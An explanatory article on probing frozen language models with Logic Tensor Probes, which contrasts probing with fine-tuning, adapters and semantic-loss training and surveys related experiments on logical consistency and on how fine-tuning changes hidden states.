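# Probing a frozen language model with a separate logic framework

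## Frozen models, probes and logical formulas

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Given the sentence "Gordon is a German Shepherd", it can continue with a sensible remark about walks or dog food. It is harder to tell whether the model has also inferred that Gordon is a carnivore, and where inside the model that inference would happen. Asking the model directly doesn't show where the inference happens, and a correct answer could come from memory rather than reasoning.

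In *Probing LLMs for logical reasoning*, Manigrasso, Schouten and colleagues (2024) left the language model unchanged and trained a second, much smaller system, built from formal logic, on the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

### Inside a language model

Before the model processes a sentence, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens' vectors into each vector, and a feedforward step then transforms each vector separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. OpenLLaMA-7b, one of the two models in the 2024 paper, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a sentence of eight tokens yields 256 hidden states, or about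 a million numbers.

Each location in the model is therefore a combination of a layer and a token. In OpenLLaMA, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so the hidden states for "Gordon" at the start of the sentence cannot contain information about his breed, which comes later. BERT, the other model in the paper, attends in both directions.

The weights are the numbers that govern all these steps. Training sets them, and they then stay the same whatever the model reads, while the hidden states are computed anew for every sentence. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this with two kinds of human belief. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. A network's counterpart to such a standing belief would lie in its weights, and its counterpart to a judgement active at the moment would lie in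 its activations. On that picture, whatever the model has learned about German Shepherds in general is stored in the weights, and whatever it infers about Gordon must appear in the hidden states.

Freezing a model means holding its weights fixed while something else learns from its activations. Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues the training and changes the weights. A frozen model still processes text, and it produces the same hidden states for the same sentence before, during and after the experiment.

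### What a probe measures

A probe is a small model that predicts a property from another model's hidden states. To build one for "carnivore", a researcher runs a few thousand sentences about animals through the frozen model, saves the hidden states at one layer, such as layer 10, and labels each sentence by whether its animal is a carnivore. The researcher then trains a classifier on most of these examples and tests it on the rest. If it does well on those, the hidden states at that layer contain something that correlates with being a carnivore.

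In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the original model *f* maps an input *x* to an output *ŷ*, and *f_l(x)* is its representation of *x* at layer *l*. The probe *g* maps *f_l(x)* to a property *ẑ*. The model and the probe each have their own task and training data, and only *f_l(x)* passes from the model to the probe.

Many probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the hidden state by a learned coefficient, add up the results and turn the sum into a prediction. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once without affecting it. They trained a separate probe at each of many points in a network, so the scores can be plotted against depth. In an image classifier with sixteen main blocks, the probes' error at naming what a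 photograph showed fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, with almost no increases in between.

Language models tend to show a different pattern across layers. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how many more tokens a model would write before it stopped. The error was high in the early layers, dropped through the middle third and then levelled off. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) ran more than 144,000 probing evaluations on vision and language models and found that the last layer, the usual place to probe, was often not the best one. For language models, probing at a fixed spot 60% of the way up achieved on average 86% of the gain from an exhaustive search for the best spot.

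It is tempting to read a rising curve as the place where the information comes into being. Alain and Bengio explain why that is wrong. A layer works only on what the previous layer hands it, so the complete output of a layer can never hold more information about the input than the layer below did. What later layers can do is rearrange information so that a simple classifier can get at it. Their illustration is a photograph of a lion next to the same file printed as raw code: the code holds at least as much information, but only the photograph is any use to someone standing in front of the lion. (A single token's hidden state is a different matter. It can gain information from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from other tokens.)

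The sentence about Gordon names his breed, which is all a well-informed reader needs to conclude that he is a carnivore. Training a carnivore probe at layer 0, where each vector depends only on its own token, would help show whether the probe relies on the breed name alone. If it did as well there as at higher layers, it would probably be detecting a fact about the word "Shepherd" and little about Gordon. The length probe in *How Much is Left?* did far worse at layer 0 than a probe on all layers together, so its signal was not a property of the current token alone.

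### The logic needed

An ordinary probe attaches a label, such as "carnivore", to a vector. A statement such as "Gordon is a carnivore" has parts that fit together in a particular way, which a label doesn't capture. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, which could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Formal logic provides a way to write down which one it is.

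First-order logic begins with objects, such as Gordon. A predicate is a symbol for a property of objects or a relation between them, and one predicate applied to its arguments makes an atomic formula:

isOfClass(Gordon, GermanShepherd)

In ordinary logic, an atomic formula is either true or false, and connectives build larger formulas from smaller ones. "Not A", written ¬A, is true when A is false. "A and B", written A ∧ B, is true when both parts are. "If A then B", written A → B, is false only when A is true and B is false. Oddly, this makes "if Gordon is a tulip, then Gordon is a carnivore" true because Gordon is not a tulip.

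With a second predicate for broad groups of animals, which Manigrasso and colleagues call macroclasses, the sentence "Gordon is a German Shepherd and Gordon is a carnivore" becomes

isOfClass(Gordon, GermanShepherd) ∧ isOfMacroclass(Gordon, Carnivore)

This is a simplified version of the formula in the paper, which also has predicates for the name, the verb, the subject and the object.

A general rule needs one more symbol, ∀, which means "for all":

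∀x (isOfClass(x, GermanShepherd) → isOfMacroclass(x, Carnivore))

Deduction is now mechanical. We substitute Gordon for x, and since the "if" part is true of him, the "then" part follows. But the "and" formula contains no arrow. It is true whenever both halves are true, regardless of how anyone arrived at them, so its truth alone doesn't show that a deduction took place.

A knowledge base is a set of formulas that a logic framework has to make true, typically a mix of particular facts and general rules. In *Logic Tensor Networks*, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) give a small example about fourteen people, with facts about who smokes and who is friends with whom, and rules such as "if x smokes and y is x's friend, then y smokes". This knowledge base contradicts itself. Person *a* smokes and has *b* as a friend, so the rule implies that *b* smokes, but one of the facts is that *b* does not.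 Classical logic can't handle this well, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Many rules about the world hold only most of the time, so a logic meant for learning from data has to allow for exceptions.

### Decodable, used, derived

Suppose a probe at layer 10 correctly predicts that Gordon is a carnivore. Whether the model relies on this information and whether it arrived at it by reasoning are separate questions, and each needs different evidence.

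The probe's success shows that the information is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can predict it from the hidden states. This is a weaker finding than it sounds, because the probe was also trained. The hidden states for "German Shepherd" differ from those for "saiga" (a kind of antelope), if only because the words differ. With enough labelled examples, a probe can learn to classify vectors like the first as "carnivore" and vectors like the second as "not carnivore". The link between breed and diet may therefore exist only in the probe and not in the language model.

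The model *uses* the information if its output depends on it. A model that continues "Gordon is a German Shepherd and he lives in" with "Munich" very likely doesn't use information about his diet, even if a probe could read the diet from every layer. An intervention can test this by removing the information from the hidden state during the run, without changing the weights, and checking whether the prediction changes.

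Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a gap between what probes can decode and what a model uses in two-layer transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth from the hidden states, but removing the directions that the depth probe relied on did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner eliminated nearly all of that accuracy. A further test suggested that the attention step does use some of the decodable structure. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the reverse mismatch in vision models that count objects. Swapping some hidden states changed the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from those states.

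The model *derived* the information if it got from "German Shepherd" to "carnivore" by a logical step, applying something like the general rule to Gordon's case. Even a successful intervention would not prove that it did. Suppose the model completes "For dinner Gordon eats" with "meat", and stops doing so once someone erases the carnivore information. This shows that the model uses the information, but the information may have come from an association between German Shepherds and meat that the model learned in training. Manigrasso and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model might recall a stored association instead of reasoning from scratch, and they do not claim that a successful probe always proves the reasoning it describes.

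Models can also make inferences in ways that fall between recall and deduction. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, studied how models pass a new property from a category to its members. The models did this more readily when the member both belonged to the category and closely resembled it. Strict deduction would ignore resemblance, because a Chihuahua is as much a dog as a German Shepherd is. The training set in *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) consists of made-up sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly", which give creatures properties but never name a category or state a rule. If a model trained on them extends a property from one creature to its nearest relative, it must be using the pattern of shared properties.

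Some trace of the steps would count in favour of derivation, which is one reason for probing layer by layer. Manigrasso and colleagues expected that a model reasoning deductively would satisfy different statements best at different depths, and they looked for that in the curves. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes a similar progression in the field at large, from asking whether a model encodes a property, to whether some component causes a behaviour, to what algorithm connects the input to the output. In this account, probing answers only the first question.

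### Where the idea came from

Belinkov traces probing back to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word vectors to see which grammatical and semantic properties they captured. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) extended the approach to whole sentences in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, and compared it to the way neuroscientists decode patterns of brain activity. A probe for "the professor recommends someone" could succeed just by detecting "professor" and "recommends", so they wanted the negative examples to contain both words in other roles. In a small trial, every sentence contained "school", and the probe had to tell whether the school was doing something or having something done to it. The probe did no better than chance on sentence vectors that averaged the word vectors, which loses the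 word order, but was right 91% of the time on vectors that kept the order.

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) came closer to the question about Gordon. They trained networks on spelled-out sums such as "ten minus (five plus three)" and considered two ways of solving them. After reading "three", a network that keeps a running total would hold 2, while one that works out the bracket first would hold 8. The researchers trained "diagnostic classifiers" to read such intermediate values from the hidden states and found that the networks followed something close to the running total. The probes therefore tested a hypothesis about how the networks solved the sums, as well as checking for a property.

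The logical part of the idea comes from neurosymbolic learning, a field that tries to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez dealt with contradictions like the one about *b*'s smoking by giving every formula a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In their system, Real Logic, a neural network called the Logic Tensor Network learns to satisfy a knowledge base as well as it can. Later researchers mostly attached such networks to other models during training to make those models more logically consistent.

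Manigrasso and colleagues reversed this arrangement by using a Logic Tensor Network to probe a main model whose weights were frozen. As far as they knew, they were the first to do this, and they named the result the Logic Tensor Probe. The user writes a small knowledge base and matching English sentences, trains the probe on simple statements, and then scores it on compound statements that were not in its training, such as the formula about Gordon.

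## Training a probe while the model stays fixed, and how this differs from fine-tuning

A Logic Tensor Probe has its own weights, and training adjusts only those. The language model's weights never change, and the model only supplies the data used to train the probe.

### Two objectives

A frozen model always computes the same hidden states for the same text, so it only needs to run once per sentence. A classifier can then learn from the saved hidden states and their labels as it would from any other dataset.

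Training starts with a loss, a number that is high when the predictions are bad. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, and every parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Probing and fine-tuning both work this way, but they adjust different parameters:

Probing: minimise over φ the sum Σᵢ loss( *g*(*f_l*(*xᵢ*; θ₀); φ), *zᵢ* )

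Fine-tuning: minimise over θ the sum Σᵢ loss( *f*(*xᵢ*; θ), *yᵢ* )

As before, *f* is the language model, *f_l* gives its hidden state at layer *l*, and *g* is the probe. The model's weights are θ, and θ₀ is their values when probing began. The probe's parameters are φ. The label *zᵢ* is a property of the text *xᵢ*, such as the animal's diet, and *yᵢ* is the output the fine-tuned model should produce. In the probing objective, θ₀ is a constant, so no gradient reaches the model.

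Suppose a linear probe gives "carnivore" a probability of 0.3 for a sentence whose correct label is "carnivore". The gradient for the carnivore coefficients is (0.3 − 1) times the hidden state, so training adds a small multiple of that hidden state to the coefficients. This raises the probability for similar sentences. The calculation uses only the probe's prediction, the label and the saved hidden state, so the language model needn't be in memory.

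Fine-tuning continues the calculation into the model, working out how the loss depends on the last layer's weights, then on the weights of the layer below, and so on down to the first. In most software, a single instruction can stop this calculation at the hidden state.

A Logic Tensor Network becomes a Logic Tensor Probe when the training error is stopped before it reaches the main network. Manigrasso and colleagues explain that the framework normally supplies an auxiliary loss, an extra term that pushes a main network towards satisfying the formulas. Suppose "Gordon is a carnivore" has a truth value of 0.3. With an auxiliary loss, training would change the main network until its vectors for German Shepherds made the statement truer. A high truth value at the end would then result from the training and would not show what the network had represented beforehand. With a Logic Tensor Probe,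 the same error changes only the probe.

### Running the text once

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*, used the procedure on hospital records. They wrote out 13,645 hospital stays as text and ran them through MedGemma-27B, a medical language model with 62 layers. At each of five layers, they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens into one vector per stay and trained a linear classifier to sort the vectors into seven diagnosis categories. They optimised only the classifiers' parameters. On 2,047 stays kept for testing, the probe at the last layer chose the right category 88.86% of the time. LAAT, a specialised network for assigning diagnosis codes to clinical notes, was right 88.37% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

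A researcher can save the average of a sentence's hidden states, the vector for a single token, or the vectors for all tokens. The Logic Tensor Probe needs all of them because it learns which tokens to use. Its training set for the animal sentences has 6,014 statements. At eight tokens per sentence and two bytes per number, the hidden states would take up about 394 megabytes for one OpenLLaMA layer and about 12.6 gigabytes for all 32. Saving one vector per sentence would take only 49 megabytes per layer.

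The probe itself can be tiny. The animal knowledge base has eight macroclasses, so a linear probe for them needs 8 × 4,096 coefficients plus eight constants, or 32,776 parameters. OpenLLaMA has about 7 billion, more than 200,000 times as many. Even a separate probe for each of the 32 layers would bring the total only to about a million, and an ordinary laptop can train them. (The Logic Tensor Probe is larger than this, since it also has to find the subject, verb and object.)

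Still, 32,776 parameters is a lot for 6,014 examples. A probe this large may fit its training examples very well without generalizing, so it should be judged only by its score on examples it wasn't trained on.

### What freezing secures

Freezing keeps the model as it was before the test, so training the probe cannot have added information about carnivores to it. Freezing also makes comparisons cleaner, because if a probe at layer 24 does better than one at layer 8, the difference can't come from a change in the model between the two measurements.

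Freezing the model doesn't stop the probe from learning the task itself. Liu and colleagues' probe was right 88.42% of the time at layer 2 and 91.79% at layer 62, on a lenient measure that also accepts certain closely related diagnoses. By layer 2 the model has done very little of its computation, so most of what the probe needed was probably available from the wording of the records. The probe could have learned to link that wording to a diagnosis during its own training. Accuracy at the last layer stayed about the same when Liu and colleagues masked about 93,000 words that named a diagnosis and retrained the probes, so the probes weren't simply relying on records that named the diagnosis.

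A frozen model may also differ from the model people have in mind. Manigrasso and colleagues used a quantised version of OpenLLaMA, with weights compressed to four bits each. This reduces the space for 7 billion weights from about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits to about 3.5, but four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so almost every weight shifts a little. The file name, open-llama-7b-open-instruct-GPTQ, suggests that someone had also fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. The results describe this altered model, and extending them to the original OpenLLaMA assumes that the alterations hardly affected the hidden states that matter.

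The text around the sentence also affects the hidden states. Liu and colleagues therefore ended every record with the same question about the diagnosis, so that differences in the question wouldn't cause a difference in scores between two kinds of record.

### Training logic into the model

Researchers can also use logical formulas to change a model until its answers satisfy them. A common tool for this is the semantic loss. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined it for networks that output a probability for each of several yes-or-no statements. Imagine drawing a truth value for each statement at random, using the network's probabilities. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the draw satisfies the constraint. For a constraint α and probabilities *p*, up to a constant factor, it is

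*L*(α, *p*) = −log Σ Π *pᵢ* Π (1 − *pⱼ*)

The sum runs over every combination of truth values that makes α true. In each combination, *i* runs over the true statements and *j* over the false ones.

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) applied this to a language model in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*. One of their example rules is that if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal. To get the probabilities, they ask the model questions such as "Is a daffodil a flower?" and measure how likely it is to answer "Yes". Suppose this gives 0.9 for "flower" and 0.6 for "mortal". The rule fails only if the daffodil is a flower and isn't mortal, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.64, and the loss is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45.

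Training can reduce this loss by raising the probability of "mortal", as intended, or by lowering the probability of "flower", because an implication with a false "if" part counts as true. The second way, called vacuous satisfaction, would make the model more consistent but less accurate. Calanzone and colleagues addressed this by adding known facts to the constraint. If the constraint also includes the statement that a daffodil is a flower, it is satisfied only when the daffodil is both a flower and mortal. The probability of that combination is 0.54, and training can raise it only by making the model more confident of both statements.

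Xu and colleagues proved that the semantic loss is, up to a constant factor, the only loss that meets a short list of axioms. It follows that two formulas with the same meaning always have the same loss. Fuzzy logics, including Real Logic, don't generally guarantee this. If A has a truth value of 0.6 and "and" is computed by multiplication, "A and A" has a truth value of 0.36, although it means the same as A. Under the semantic loss, both have a probability of 0.6.

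A logical loss can change what a network learns even when the logic contains very little information. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, with the constraint that each image shows exactly one digit, without specifying which. The constraint pushed the network to confidently predict a single digit for each unlabelled image, and accuracy rose from 78.46% to 98.38%.

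Text is harder because a language model's choice of each token depends on the tokens before it. Computing the exact chance that the tenth token of a reply will be a particular swear word would require adding up the probabilities of every possible sequence of nine tokens before it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁴² such sequences. Calanzone and colleagues avoid this problem by asking a separate question about each fact and looking only at the start of each answer. But they then have to treat the answers as independent of each other given the model's internal state, which they acknowledge can bias what the model learns.

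Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, found an approximation that works on whole sequences:

1. The model generates a sample sequence.
2. The method replaces each token in turn with every possible alternative and runs the variants through the model, to find out how likely each token is given all the others.
3. Close to the sample, it treats the positions as independent, which makes the constraint's probability feasible to compute.
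4. Training then reduces the probability of variants that break the constraint.

With this loss, a small network solved 28.2% of Sudoku puzzles correctly, up from 22.4%. Ahmed and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, with a constraint against a list of offensive words. The original model produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 34.1% of prompts. Fine-tuning it on its own non-toxic output reduced this share to 14.1%, and adding the logical loss reduced it to 9.8%. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

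*Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (2023) describes a different design, in which a language model extracts family relationships from a story and a separate logic program infers others, such as that Anne is Dorothy's niece. Because the logic program is differentiable, errors in its conclusions can be used to train the language model. The training objective also includes a semantic loss, which penalises impossible combinations of relationships.

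### What a gain in consistency shows

The most detailed results come from Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, who call their models LoCo-LMs. They trained Llama-2-7B, which is about the same size as OpenLLaMA, on 1,072 facts about seven entities, together with general rules, and tested it on 12,636 facts about 85 entities. They then averaged six scores between 0 and 1 for factual accuracy and several kinds of consistency. Training on a combination of implication and negation raised the average from 0.41 to 0.80, compared with 0.55 for a Llama-2 model ten times the size.

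The 2025 survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* lists LoCo-LMs as a method for compositional consistency, which means staying consistent when combining several facts and rules. This consistency is a property of a model's answers, so a model could achieve it by applying rules or by learning a large set of answers that happen to fit together.

Some of the other scores suggest that the training had a narrow effect. When Calanzone and colleagues trained the model on implication alone, it scored 0.98 on both factual accuracy and implication. But its score for negation fell from 0.34 to 0.01, so it gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. It also scored only 0.52 on reversed implications, such as "if a daffodil is not mortal, then it is not a flower", although these are logically equivalent to the originals. The semantic loss treats equivalent formulas alike,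 but the model answers questions in English, and its training didn't include questions like "Is a daffodil not mortal?"

After training on the properties of six broad classes, such as dogs and boats, the model's average consistency on 432 narrower classes that it hadn't been trained on rose from 0.53 to 0.65, although its score on reversed implications fell from 0.84 to 0.59. With the combined constraint, Llama-2-7B's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 52.3 to 62.2, although Calanzone and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't harm fluency.

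A gain like the one from 0.41 to 0.80 shows that training can make the model answer more consistently, but not that the original model already contained the inferences. Calanzone and colleagues point out that someone could use the same method to train a model on invalid rules. If that worked, the model would consistently draw false conclusions, and this consistency wouldn't be evidence of what it had represented before training.

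Failure after fine-tuning is also hard to interpret. In another experiment, Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned Macaw-Large, a question-answering model, on a set of facts with an ordinary loss. Its overall accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.03 out of 1. About 90% of the facts in the data were false, so the model had learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. When fine-tuned with the semantic loss and the rules, the same model reached 0.96. The low score was therefore a result of the training method and gave almost no information about what Macaw-Large could do.

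### Adapters and learned prompts

Some methods change what a model computes without changing its original weights. They exist mainly because full fine-tuning takes a lot of memory. For each weight, training typically stores the weight itself, a gradient and two running averages, so a model with 7 billion weights requires about 28 billion stored numbers.

An adapter is a small set of new weights that a researcher adds inside the model. In a popular version called LoRA, the original weight matrix *W* stays fixed and training adjusts two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, so that the layer computes *Wx* + *BAx* instead of *Wx*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. If *A* is 8 by 4,096 and *B* is 4,096 by 8, they have 65,536 entries in total.

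A learned prompt consists of extra vectors placed before the text's word vectors, with nothing added to the layers. Training adjusts these vectors until the model gives the desired outputs. Twenty of them would have 81,920 parameters in OpenLLaMA. In both methods, the gradient has to pass through the model to reach the new parameters, but the original weights don't change.

Researchers often call the underlying model "frozen" even when they train an adapter or a learned prompt, which can be confusing. Calanzone and colleagues trained four-bit Llama models with LoRA, so the original weights stayed fixed. They call this fine-tuning, and it does change the model's behaviour. A practical test is to give the model the same text before and after training and compare the hidden states, which are identical if only a probe was trained but differ if an adapter was. A learned prompt also changes the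 hidden states of the text's own tokens, because those tokens now attend to the extra vectors. Removing the adapter or prompt restores the original model exactly, whereas undoing full fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the original.

Liu and colleagues trained an "adapter" with 2.8 million parameters to transfer their method to a second hospital dataset. By this test, the adapter is closer to a probe, because it works on vectors the frozen model has already produced and sends nothing back into the model.

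Even a prompt in ordinary words can change the results. Llama-2-7B's average score in the consistency tests was 0.41 with plain questions, 0.48 with a few examples in the prompt and 0.59 with instructions to reason step by step. The score rose without any training, so a low score under one prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

### What fine-tuning does to hidden states

Researchers can also probe a model after fine-tuning it, keeping the fine-tuned model frozen, to find out what the training changed inside it.

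Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, did this with models of the same general type as BERT. Each of their four datasets gives the model a list of facts and rules and a conclusion, and the model has to decide, for example, whether the conclusion is true or false. Most of the models learned the tasks reasonably well. RoBERTa-large, which they studied most closely, reached 99.8% on RuleTaker and 72.7% on LogicNLI, which covers a wider range of logic and has four possible answers.

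They then tested whether the skill was general, using a method they call cross-probing. They took a copy of RoBERTa-large they had fine-tuned on one dataset, removed its output layer, froze the rest and trained a new probe on each of the four datasets. If fine-tuning on RuleTaker had taught the model to reason, its hidden states should also have been useful for LogicNLI. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent for the original model and three of the fine-tuned copies.

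| RoBERTa-large | Probe on FOLIO | Probe on LogicNLI | Probe on RuleTaker | Probe on SimpleLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.9 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 61.2 |
| Fine-tuned on LogicNLI | 36.6 | 68.0 | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| Fine-tuned on RuleTaker | 40.3 | 36.0 | 99.4 | 62.9 |
| Fine-tuned on SimpleLogic | 32.9 | 25.4 | 51.0 | 92.4 |
| Always the commonest answer | 35.3 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The original model's hidden states were of almost no use except on SimpleLogic, the most restricted of the datasets. On each of LogicNLI, RuleTaker and SimpleLogic, the copy fine-tuned on that dataset scored far higher than the copies fine-tuned on other datasets. Some learning carried over, notably from LogicNLI to RuleTaker, where accuracy rose from 50.0% to 69.4%. But fine-tuning on SimpleLogic did not help on any other dataset, and fine-tuning on the others hardly helped on SimpleLogic, even though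 SimpleLogic uses only a small part of the logic they cover.

Pirozelli and colleagues also probed the fine-tuned copies layer by layer. Probe accuracy stayed near the original model's level through the lower and middle layers and rose steeply in the last few. They conclude that the models had mostly learned statistical features of each dataset and little general reasoning. The cross-probing results support this conclusion better than the layer-by-layer results do, since a general method of reasoning could also appear late in a network.

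The original model's poor scores are less conclusive because the probes used only the hidden state of a special token at the start of the text. RoBERTa was originally trained to fill in missing words, which does little to encourage a summary of the whole argument in that token, so other tokens may have held useful information. Pirozelli and colleagues also caution that their results may not extend to other kinds of model or to much larger ones.

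A more recent experiment suggests that fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's reasoning without making much more of that reasoning readable from the hidden states. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions to logic problems. They compared four styles of solution, one in plain English and three in logical symbols. The English solutions worked best overall. On FLD, a set of artificial problems that take up to 19 steps, training on them raised Llama's accuracy from 31.7% to 67.5% and Qwen's from 46.6% to 71.0%.

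They then froze the models and trained linear probes on the hidden state of the last token in the last layer. One probe was trained to identify which of several possible next steps followed from what the solution had already established. Its score rose from 32.0 to 51.5 for Llama after fine-tuning on English solutions. For Qwen, it rose only from 43.3 to 44.3, although Qwen's accuracy on the problems had risen by 24 points. Another test measured how many steps before the end of a solution the final answer could first be decoded by a probe. This barely changed, from 8.0 to 8.5 steps for Llama and from 8.6 to 8.2 for Qwen.

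Zhou and colleagues infer that fine-tuning mainly improved the models' ability to write out a solution step by step, and did little to help them reach the answer internally at an earlier stage. The results are consistent with this, but the models may have changed in ways that the probes couldn't detect. The test set had only 100 problems, and the probes used only the last layer, which Odonnat and colleagues found is often not the best one to probe.

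Conversely, a probe's score can stay the same while the hidden states change a great deal. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. One was the base model, and the other had been trained on school mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the more successful ones more likely. Nabi trained probes on the hidden states to distinguish 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions.

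At the best layer, the probe ranked every mathematics problem above every factual question in both versions. A linear probe effectively measures how far a hidden state lies along one direction, so Nabi could also check whether that direction was the same before and after the training. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles. The cosine averaged about 0.45 across the 28 layers, with a low of 0.17 in the middle of the network.

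Part of that difference may mean little, because many different directions will separate two groups that are far apart. Even within the base model, two ways of finding the direction gave directions with a cosine as low as about 0.73 between them, though both separated the prompts almost perfectly. But Nabi also compared the two versions' hidden states for the same prompts directly, without using labels, and found that the states themselves had changed. They were nearly identical at layer 1, with a cosine of 0.99, but far apart at layer 28, with a cosine of 0.49.

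The experiment has two other weaknesses. A classifier based only on which words each prompt contained was right 96% of the time, so the probes may have detected little more than mathematical vocabulary. Nabi also used a second version that someone else had trained, so any other difference in how they prepared it would have affected the same measurements.

When a model is still in development, a probe trained on one version may not work on the next, because its coefficients were fitted to the old hidden states. Training a new probe solves that problem, but even if it scores as well as the old one, that doesn't show that the model still represents the property in the same way.

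### Choosing a method

The right method depends on whether the question is about a model as it stands or about what further training could make of it.

| | Probe on a frozen model | Adapter or learned prompt | Full fine-tuning, with or without a logical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training updates | The probe's parameters | New weights or input vectors; the original weights stay fixed | The model's own weights |
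| What success shows | The property is decodable from the existing hidden states | A small addition can produce the behaviour | Training can produce the behaviour |
| What failure shows | This probe did not find the property at this layer with this data | This addition and this training were not enough | This data, loss and training procedure did not work |
| Cost for a model with 7 billion weights | One run of the text, storage for the hidden states and about 33,000 parameters for a linear probe with eight classes | Gradients through the whole model, but few new parameters | Gradients and updates for all 7 billion weights |
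| When to choose it | To study a model as it is | To change behaviour cheaply or reversibly | To change behaviour when cost matters less and the original need not survive |

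## How Real Logic becomes a probe

An ordinary probe learns from hidden states and labels, while the Logic Tensor Probe learns from formulas. To train on them, it uses Real Logic to turn a formula such as "Gordon is a carnivore" into a number that gradient descent can improve.

### Degrees of truth

Real Logic gives every symbol a numerical meaning, called its grounding. An object becomes a vector, and a predicate becomes a function that takes vectors and returns a truth value between 0 and 1. (Logicians more often use "grounding" for replacing a variable with a name, as when x becomes Gordon.) A variable stands for a list of vectors, usually a batch of examples, so a predicate applied to it returns one truth value per example.

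Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, writing with Badreddine and Spranger, distinguish groundings fixed by the user from those learned in training in a fuller account of the framework. For example, a photograph's grounding is fixed as its pixel values, while the grounding of "is a dog" might be a neural network whose weights start out random.

Connectives become arithmetic. For two formulas with truth values *a* and *b*, the operators that these researchers recommend are:

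- not *a* = 1 − *a*
- *a* and *b* = *ab*
- *a* or *b* = *a* + *b* − *ab*
- *a* implies *b* = 1 − *a* + *ab*

If every value is exactly 0 or 1, these operators give the same answers as ordinary logic. For values in between, they work a little like the rules for combining probabilities of independent events. If three atomic formulas have truth values of 0.9, 1 and 0.8, their conjunction has a truth value of 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is lower than any of the three. The implication from the first to the third has a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

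Some laws of ordinary logic fail here. For example, "A or not A" has a truth value of only 0.75 when A is 0.5, instead of always being true. Other laws still hold. An implication and its contrapositive ("if a daffodil is not mortal, then it is not a flower") always have the same truth value, which is the law that Llama-2 had trouble with after training.

Other operators also agree with ordinary logic at 0 and 1. The Gödel version of "and" takes the smaller of the two values, and the Łukasiewicz version takes *a* + *b* − 1, or 0 if that is negative. For the three atoms above, they give 0.8 and 0.7 instead of 0.72, and the gaps grow quickly as formulas get longer.

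### "For all"

A general statement has to combine the truth values of many examples into one. Taking the lowest value would be closest to ordinary logic, but a single mislabelled example could then sink a rule that holds a thousand times. Real Logic uses a softer measure based on the errors, meaning the distances from 1:

for all (*a*₁, …, *aₙ*) = 1 − ( (1/*n*) Σ (1 − *aᵢ*)^*p* )^(1/*p*)

Suppose a formula has truth values of 0.72, 0.9 and 0.3 for three sentences. The errors are 0.28, 0.1 and 0.7. With *p* = 2, we square them, average the squares to get 0.193, and take the square root, which is about 0.44. "For all" therefore has a truth value of about 0.56. This is lower than the plain mean of 0.64 because squaring gives more weight to the third sentence's large error.

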